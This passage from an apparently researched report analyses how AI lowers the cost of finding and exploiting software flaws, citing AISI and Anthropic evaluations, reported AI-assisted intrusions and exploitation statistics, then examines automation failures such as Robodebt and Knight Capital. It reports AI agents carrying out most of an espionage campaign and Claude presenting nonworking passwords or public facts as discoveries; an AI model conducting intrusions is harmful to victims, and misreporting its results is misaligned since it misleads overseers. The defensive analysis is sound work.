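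The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would find it. Someone who wanted only the most serious flaw had to pay for the whole $20,000 search. That search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 and all were worth having, each cost about $500.

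These prices exclude what Anthropic paid professionals to check reports before sending them to maintainers. People checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That suggests less checking could be enough, though Anthropic had not yet dropped it.

It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for the same money. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organizations were 262% above the 2025 average in May 2026. Epoch AI notes that spending also rose sharply at the time, and that Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and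 raised four false alarms.

### What a larger token budget buys

Spending more on each attempt used to make little difference, because models lost track of what they were doing or repeated their mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that this changed with models released around November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

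AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. As a formula,

success rate = a + b × log₂(token budget)

where b is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. The first 5.4 points cost 2 million extra tokens, and the next 5.4 points after 50 million would cost another 50 million. The formula can't hold forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, and AISI had too few attempts to measure the curve precisely.

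Fuzzing has similar diminishing returns, and here they also limit the effect of a price cut. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the same money buys ten times as many, or about 3.3 doublings. In this example, that raises the success rate by 18 points, from 30% to 48%.

A higher success rate can also mean a higher cost per success. If every attempt uses its full allowance, the short attempts in AISI's example use 40 million tokens per success (2 million divided by 0.05), and the long ones use 167 million. Someone with many easy targets would do better with short attempts, but these may never work on a hard target. On a set of difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell as the budget grew, because short attempts rarely succeeded, then rose as models spent more tokens on attempts that could no longer succeed.

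### Thirty-two steps through a simulated company

AISI also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and was still making progress when the tokens ran out. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts.

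A full run on this network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview launched at five times the price, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. If it read and wrote in the same proportions, a run cost about $425. A completed attack would cost about $1,400 if three runs in ten succeeded, and about $700 if six in ten did. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed Mythos Preview's successor at $8 and $40. With no improvement in ability, the lower price would reduce the $700 to around $230.

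Even $1,400 is probably less than an expert would charge for 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. In a real network, an attacker whose attempt failed could lose the access they started with. The estimates also leave out the cost of getting that access.

### Cheaper models that anyone can download

The cheapest attempts come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with closed models that had performed about as well on AISI's shorter tasks a few months earlier. The cost comparison used only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

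| Model | Cost per task solved | Cost of a 100-million-token network run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $15.17 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $6.12 | about $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | $12.50 | about $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $0.28 | $1.19 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did the same tasks as Opus 4.5 for about a forty-fifth of the price, and GLM-5.2 did the same tasks as Opus 4.6 for a little under half the price. These comparisons use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the actual costs may differ. The tasks were also relatively easy for the models, since both models in each pair succeeded on every attempt.

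On the simulated network, the cheaper models made less progress. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but those runs would not complete the attack if they all stopped at the same step.

In one test, the price of finding a flaw fell even faster than AISI's comparison suggests. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes tests on a critical flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An earlier model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells automated bug finding and chose the flaw, and a single successful run may be lucky, as the $50 run on OpenBSD was. The results show that an individual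 could now afford to find this flaw, but they can't establish how fast prices fall in general.

### The same result gets cheaper while the best gets more expensive

Broader price data comes from ordinary AI benchmarks. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on science, mathematics and programming tests by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the fall at about 13-fold a year. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best models on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

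The price of a given score can fall while the price of the best score rises, because the two prices are for different models. Suppose the best model of one year scores 50% on a test and costs $100 to run. A year later, a small new model also scores 50% but costs $10, a tenth as much. The new best model scores 80% and costs $500, five times as much as the old best, because it is larger and reasons at greater length.

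Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to better algorithms, better hardware and competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, whose sellers have less room for profit, and removed the fall in hardware prices. They estimate that algorithms account for about a threefold improvement per year. On the science test, the price of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Once some model has a very difficult ability, that ability may therefore become affordable faster than the average suggests.

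As with training costs, the biggest spenders get new abilities first, and others get them more cheaply later. A gang that only uses known techniques can wait for prices to fall, but someone searching for new flaws in a well-tested browser may need the most expensive model.

However, an expensive model can still be cheaper per success. Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for already patched Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so if attempts were about equally long, each of its exploits cost roughly an eighteenth as much. The gain was smaller on ExploitGym, a test with 898 known vulnerabilities and a two-hour limit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 successes for Mythos Preview and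 15 for Opus 4.6, so under the same assumption each Mythos Preview exploit cost about half as much.

### A falling price with a fixed budget

The price trends make it tempting to predict the number of successful attacks by simple division. Take an invented attacker with $1,000 and 100 targets. An attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, so the attacker makes one attempt on each target and can expect two successes:

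$1,000 ÷ $10 × 0.02 = 2

The formula gives 20 successes if the price falls tenfold to $1, and 200 if it falls to 10 cents, but 200 is impossible because there are only 100 targets. If each target counts once and all attempts are independent, ten attempts per target would break into about 18 targets, and a hundred per target would break into about 87.

But the success rate can average 2% without being 2% on every target. The model might have a 20% chance per attempt on ten of the targets and no chance on the other 90, because breaking into those takes an idea the model never produces. One attempt on each target would still give two successes on average, the same as with a uniform 2% chance, but the results would diverge with further attempts.

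| Price per attempt | Attempts per target | Targets broken, if each attempt has a 2% chance | Targets broken, if only ten are within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $1 | 10 | 18 | 9 |
| $0.10 | 100 | 87 | 10 |

In the last column, the first tenfold price cut lowers the cost of each success from $500 to $112, but the second lowers it only to $100. By then the model has broken into nearly everything it can, and the other attempts fail for the same reason as before.

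Real models are probably somewhere between the two columns. Xiao and colleagues found that newer models gained less from repeated attempts than models from a year earlier, and they think this is because newer models find the best approach sooner. AISI's results show that longer attempts can solve tasks that shorter ones don't, so an attacker might do better by buying a few long attempts than many short ones.

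The attacker could also spend the savings on new targets. With 1,000 similar targets and $1 attempts, one attempt on each gives 20 successes in either case, which matches the simple formula. A price cut therefore helps attackers most when they have many targets and don't care which ones they hit. Someone who wants to get into one particular company benefits more from a model that can do something new than from a cheaper one.

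### The rest of the bill

In April 2026 the software developer Drew Breunig argued from AISI's tests of Mythos Preview that if a model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays, defenders have to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers do. Willison (2026) reported his argument in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*.

This is a reasonable warning to owners who spend nothing, but the two sides' spending is hard to compare. Several attackers may each pay to find a flaw that the software's maker has to find only once. If returns diminish as they did in AISI's tests, an attacker who spends twice as much as the defender gains only a few percentage points.

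Tokens can also be a tiny part of a defender's costs. *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate by Contrast Security that scanning a program of 2 million lines with AI costs about $315 in tokens, and sorting through the results costs $128,000 in people's time. The ratio will depend on how many false alarms the scanner raises, but at those prices, making tokens ten times cheaper would save the defender $284, or about 0.2% of the total. An attacker can skip most of the sorting, because one exploitable flaw is enough and a model can test each finding by trying to exploit it on its own copy of the program.

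## Attacks and crime statistics, 2025 to 2026

Test prices show what attackers could afford, but evidence about real attacks comes mainly from companies that investigate break-ins or watch for misuse of their own products. These companies see only some attackers, and most sell security services or AI models, so they have an interest in publicizing striking cases.

### Old methods, fewer people

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. The group targeted nearly thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and broke into several of them, according to CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025). The methods were ordinary, and most of the hacking tools were freely available. Claude ran the tools, interpreted the results and worked out the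 next steps. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points in each intrusion.

If people did only 10 to 20% of the work and their time was the only bottleneck, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many intrusions. Anthropic did not measure hours, and people had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The gain was mostly in throughput, since a government's hackers could already do all of this work by hand. Carlini and colleagues had expected the models of early 2025 to do little for governments, but this group apparently found the savings in expert labor worthwhile.

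In February 2026, Amazon's security team described a much less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls, which control traffic into and out of networks, in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The owners had left the firewalls' login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw. Mirai had taken over far more devices through bad passwords ten years earlier.

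AI models wrote the attacker's tools and planned what to do inside the victims' networks. Amazon would have expected this work to require a larger and more skilled team. The attacker stole more passwords and looked for backup systems, which criminals often do before a ransomware attack. The attacker usually failed against well-secured networks and moved on to easier ones. AI therefore seems to have increased the number of victims without making any single break-in harder to prevent.

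ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an even faster case, which Google reported in September 2026. A criminal hijacked an organization's cloud computers and ran AI agents on them. The criminal used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. Stealing passwords in bulk is an old crime, but work on this scale used to take a larger group. The owner of the hijacked machines paid for some of the computing, as happens with a botnet.

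The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. Some had models draw up charts of who worked in a company's finance or security department, which used to take considerable manual effort. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google thinks AI let the group manage more exploits than would have been practical without it. Propagandists also used models to write and translate, but Google saw no breakthrough in what their campaigns could do.

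Attackers also avoid paying full price for models. The same edition describes resellers and automated sign-up systems that let attackers abuse free trials and switch between accounts. Cost estimates based on list prices, such as those for AISI's simulated network, may therefore overstate what a criminal pays.

### Exploits that AI helped to write

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a patch. In the May edition, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser, and the exploit bypassed the tool's second login step. Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained an invented severity score and an unusual number of explanatory comments.

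The flaw was a logic error of a kind that fuzzers tend to miss because it doesn't crash the program. These criminals' older tools may therefore have been unable to find it, though a person reading the code could have. The rest of the plan was familiar, in that the exploit required the attacker to already have a valid username and password, and the criminals intended to use it against many victims at once.

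The attackers may never have carried out the attack. Google alerted the software's maker, which issued a patch, and Google thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the attackers' own errors probably hindered them too. No damage is known, so the case is better evidence of what criminals are trying to do than of what they have achieved.

AI can also help attackers indirectly, when defenders use it to find flaws and then publish them. In early 2026 an automated research agent called Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that one group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things. These attackers may not have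 used AI. It isn't clear that publishing the flaw caused more harm overall, because without the disclosure somebody might have found it later and exploited it secretly for much longer.

Developers usually keep a flaw secret until they have a patch. Secrecy protects users less if attackers can find the flaw from a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". The maintainer concluded that open-source projects would have to change how they handle security problems. This is one person's experience, and the maintainer's knowledge of the software probably helped.

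In November 2026 Google described a tool that uses AI to turn published patches into exploits. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the tool did this without human involvement, and Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that it was used in real attacks. Specialists originally did this work by hand, and Brumley and colleagues automated part of it in 2008, but the new tool apparently doesn't need a specialist.

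Writing exploits faster may not by itself add many victims. A company that takes 30 days to install a patch is exposed for 29 days if an exploit takes one day to write, and for almost 30 if it takes minutes. Saving labor probably matters more. Attackers ignored most published flaws when each exploit took a specialist's time, and a tool that needs no specialist lets them try many more.

### How close attacks are to full automation

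In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI could automate many parts of an attack, but that nobody had reported an attack carried out entirely without people. The closest case it cited was semi-autonomous, with people intervening at the critical decisions, as in Anthropic's report.

People do much less in the later cases. In the six-hour password theft, agents did most of the planning, building and running after the criminal gave them instructions. The tool that Google described in November removed people from exploit writing, formerly one of the most skilled steps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (November 2026) reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

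But a person still chose the crime, hijacked the cloud computers and wrote the instructions, and someone had to make money from the stolen passwords. Storm's operators had almost fully automated sending spam by 2008, but they still depended on customers and banks. It therefore matters more which steps still need people, and whether those steps limit how many attacks a group can make, than whether an attack counts as "fully automated".

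### More exploited flaws, most of them already patched

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30, reports that monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 of the year's new vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 10.5 to about 18.

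Zero-days account for the smaller part of the rise, going from about eight a month to 11. The rest came from flaws that already had a patch, which went from two or three a month to about seven. August was unusual, with 22 zero-days. The year's other months averaged a little over nine, not far above the previous peak. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, or about eight a month, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

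Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched software and write exploits faster, instead of looking for new flaws. This would explain why exploitation of patched flaws rose more than exploitation of zero-days. But the same would have happened if attackers had not changed at all, because they had twice as many published flaws to choose from and would have found more that suited them. The monthly totals are consistent with either explanation, or both.

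ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, though they were still only 3% of the total. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this difference largely reflects researchers' choice to point their agents at important systems, so it does not necessarily mean that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws.

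### One percent

So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI is known to have found. VulnCheck, which tracks exploitation, identified 1,061 such flaws and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this roughly matches the rate for all vulnerabilities. Patrick Garrity, who did the study, concluded that AI was for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than help attackers find flaws first.

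With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Even at a constant 0.7%, attacks would increase if the number of published flaws keeps growing. At a rate of 1.3%, for example, 13 of 1,000 published flaws would be exploited, rising to 130 of 10,000.

The study also counts only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason not to report it. Most of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found were not public, so outsiders had little chance to learn about them. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one. That is 0.8% of the published flaws, which is close to the general rate, but one case is far too little evidence to tell whether the other 22,900 will be exploited as rarely once they become public.

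The study also does not measure how often attackers use AI to exploit flaws that people found. Most of the evidence in Google's study concerns this use of AI, so both studies can be right even though only one is reassuring.

VulnCheck's and Google's totals differ because they count different things. VulnCheck added almost 500 exploited vulnerabilities to its list in the first half of 2026, about 80 a month, including older ones for which it had only just found evidence of attacks. Google's 18 a month covers vulnerabilities that became public and came under attack within the same period. VulnCheck found that about 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, and that this early exploitation had not kept pace with the growth in disclosures. Its figures end in June, so they don't cover the jump in zero-days that Google recorded in August.

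### How long exploitation takes

Time-to-exploit is the time between a vulnerability's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. It is negative when the attack comes first. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, measures it from the patch's release and gives the mean for 2018, 2024 and 2025. The figures for the years between 2018 and 2024 come from *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a personal web page that collects Mandiant's earlier results.

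| Period | Mean time from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021 to 2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The mean fell by 70 days in total, 58 of them by 2023. Models at that time could not do much serious exploit work, so AI can't explain most of the fall, although it might have contributed to the remaining 12 days.

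The mean time from patch to exploitation can fall because zero-days make up a larger share of the total or because attackers keep them secret for longer, even if nobody writes exploits faster. Suppose attackers exploit half of all flaws ten days after the patch and the other half 24 days before it. The mean is −7 days, but attackers don't usually strike a week before the patch, and nobody has written an exploit from a patch in less than ten days.

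VulnCheck's figures are very different. It reports the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. A few extreme cases hardly affect a median. This median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%. Exploitation of published flaws may therefore have sped up even though zero-days became a smaller part of the list. That fits Google's finding that the growth came mainly from patched flaws, but one year's change is limited evidence.

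### Was AI the cause?

After more than 500,000 hours of investigations, Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful break-ins to human and systemic failures, and it did not consider 2025 to be the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". This is good evidence that AI had not given attackers a new way in, but much weaker evidence against amplification. The firewalls in Amazon's report were breached because of weak passwords, which is a human failure, and AI helped one attacker exploit that failure hundreds of times.

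Mandiant's figures are also mostly shares of its own investigations. Exploits accounted for 32% of the cases in which it could tell how the attacker got in, and were the most common method for the sixth year in a row. These shares don't show whether the number of attacks rose, because they would be the same if every type of attack had doubled.

Shares can still show which attacks grew relative to others. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, although many people had expected AI to make it worse by making the emails easier to write. Voice phishing, in which a person usually telephones the victim, reached 11%. Mandiant changed its categories in 2025 to separate the two more clearly, which may explain part of the drop in email phishing. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the shift to better automated filtering of email. If that's right, the effort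 of writing emails was not what held these attackers back, and reducing it did not help them get past the filters.

Criminals have also become faster without AI, by organizing better. Some groups specialize in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which may install ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in. Despite this, the share of Mandiant's cases in which the attackers tried to make money fell from 35% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

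Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study, overtaking stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in for the first time in 19 years. The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so it ends just before the models that AISI found to be much better at long attacks. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, but expected new models to make the problem worse.

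The median time to patch rose by 11 days in a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. Mandiant's figure for the mean time to exploit fell by six days between 2024 and 2025. Together, the two figures suggest that flaws stayed open to attack for about 17 days longer, and that slower patching accounted for nearly two thirds of the increase. The calculation is crude, because it mixes a median with a mean and the figures cover different organizations. But it supports the Verizon researchers' view that attackers' speed was the smaller problem.

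Losses to crime show a similar pattern over a longer period. Victims reported losses of $3.5 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2019, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Reported losses grew by about 43% a year before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and by about 27% a year afterwards. Growth might have been slower still without AI, and many victims never report a crime. But anyone who saw only the later figures could easily mistake an old trend for an effect of AI. The figures end in 2024, so they don't include the attacks from late 2025 and 2026.

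AI may do more harm by adding to defenders' workload than by helping attackers directly. Greig reports that yearly submissions to the main US vulnerability database had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Suppose a company's software needs 150 patches a month and its staff can install 200. If AI helps researchers find twice as many flaws, the software will need 300 patches a month, and the company's backlog will grow by 100 every month. The company will then be running software with more publicly known flaws, even though the software's makers have fixed more of them than before.

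## Automation that multiplies a system's own errors, 2012 to 2026

Efficiency can amplify harm even when nobody is attacking the system. An office or company that automates its work without fixing its harmful mistakes makes more of them. Two governments and a stockbroker did this before AI agents were in common use.

### Robodebt

Australians on welfare benefits report their income every two weeks, because each fortnight's payment depends on what they earned in it. For years, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. A mismatch did not by itself prove an overpayment, so an officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those most likely to involve an overpayment. In limited circumstances they divided a yearly income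 evenly across fortnights, often after the person had agreed that this matched their real earnings.

Averaging fails when income is uneven. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half. The year's income of $26,000 averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have been earning that amount while claiming to have no work. Uneven income is common. The Conversation cites official figures from 2014 in which around 53% of casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods.

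The scheme later known as Robodebt automatically averaged people's income if they did not respond or could not explain a mismatch in their income records. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints much of the official inquiry's overview, reports that the department went from a limited release of around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Officers had previously reviewed about that many files in a year, so this was a 52-fold increase. The letters were not themselves debts, but by late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

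The share of wrong debts almost certainly rose too. Officers had used averaging sparingly, and they had already reviewed the files with the strongest signs of overpayment. Robodebt made averaging the default and applied it to files with much weaker signs. It also left people to prove their income from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected to average most people's incomes.

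Faster checks also made old cases worth pursuing. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. Officers working at their old pace would have needed more than 40 years to check them all.

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. By December 2016, the press had carried many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems, then resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April that it was lawful. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke the law.

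The scheme ended in November 2019, nearly three years after the public outcry. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government later canceled the averaged debts and repaid the money. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government said most victims were targeted after the scheme's faults had become apparent.

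People had years to act, so speed does not explain this delay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal in 2015, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. If these rules had been published, outsiders could have found the averaging without relying on what officials told them.

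### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency was in financial trouble after the 2008 recession. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, a system that searched the records of claimants and employers for signs of fraud.

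Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. MiDAS put questionnaires in claimants' online mailboxes, which many had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to reply. It then sent them letters accusing them of fraud. If they did not appeal within 30 days, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. As with Robodebt, failing to reply counted against people who might never have seen the questions.

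The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state's own reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 cases that it had passed to an investigator. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that an earlier review of some of the cases found a 93% error rate. That figure is still widely quoted, but the later review covered many more cases.

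The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, but the claimant had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. The second mistake closely resembles Robodebt's averaging.

If investigators had seen every case and still been wrong 44% of the time, about 16,500 fewer of the computer's 40,195 findings would have been false. This estimate is rough because the agency did not randomly choose which cases investigators saw. The review also covers only 2013 to 2015, so it doesn't show how often investigators made the same mistakes before MiDAS. Still, the 44% error rate shows that adding a person was not enough to make the process reliable.

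MiDAS made decisions without human review for 22 months, until August 2015. It also went back through cases as old as 2007, according to Government Technology. Carr writes that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, some of whom lost their homes or went bankrupt. After a review, the state refunded more than $20.8 million. About 3,000 plaintiffs waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a further $20 million settlement.

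### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On the morning of August 1, 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, mistakenly turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million.

The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The code divided a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded until the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not retest the old code, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. The flaw did no harm for seven years because nobody ran the code.

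In July 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software that reused a setting that had once switched on an older program. A technician failed to install the new software on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server ran the older program, which kept sending orders after other traders had already filled them.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but staff did not usually read such messages. Once trading began, they looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old code on those servers too.

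A person repeating an order by hand every ten seconds would have made 270 trades during Knight's 45 minutes of faulty trading, and would probably have noticed that something was wrong. Automation removed the pauses between trades that gave a person time to notice. The total loss from such an error is roughly the loss per minute times the number of minutes until someone stops the system. Knight lost about $10 million per minute, although the exact amount depended on share prices when it closed the unwanted positions.

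An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner than the staff did. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. At that rate, even a $200 million limit would have stopped the trading in under a minute and a half.

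Knight's software used no AI, but like the Slammer worm, it worked too fast for people to intervene. The SEC warned that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". An AI agent that can trade, delete files or send messages without approval could also do harm before anyone can stop it.

### Faults too rare to show up in tests

A fault can also stay hidden because it is rare. Suppose an AI model does something harmful, such as deleting the wrong file, in a fraction p of its actions. In n actions,

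expected faults = n × p

and if the faults are independent,

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a fault rate of 1 in 100,000, this gives:

| Actions | Expected faults | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 10 million | 100 | practically certain |

If a model causes a fault in one of every 100,000 actions on average, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no faults. If customers then use it for 10 million actions a day, it will cause about 100 faults a day. The developer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault beforehand.

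A model can also be much worse than a test with no faults suggests. If the true rate were 3 faults in 1,000 actions, a test of 1,000 actions would still find none about 5% of the time, and the same customers would get 30,000 faults a day.

Cheaper models also make testing cheaper, but customers still encounter far more faults than the developer sees if use grows as fast as testing. Suppose the price falls tenfold, the developer runs ten times as many tests, and customers use the model ten times as much. The developer's chance of seeing a fault rises from 1% to 10%, while the number of faults customers encounter rises from 100 to 1,000 a day.

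A model can make more errors in total than the people it replaces, even if it is less likely to get each decision wrong. Suppose clerks make 10,000 decisions a day and get one in 1,000 wrong, which is ten errors a day. A model that gets one in 100,000 wrong would make one error every ten days on the same decisions. But if it is so cheap that its owner uses it for 10 million decisions a day, it makes 100 errors a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra decisions and whether anyone can undo the errors.

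### Forecasting from small tests

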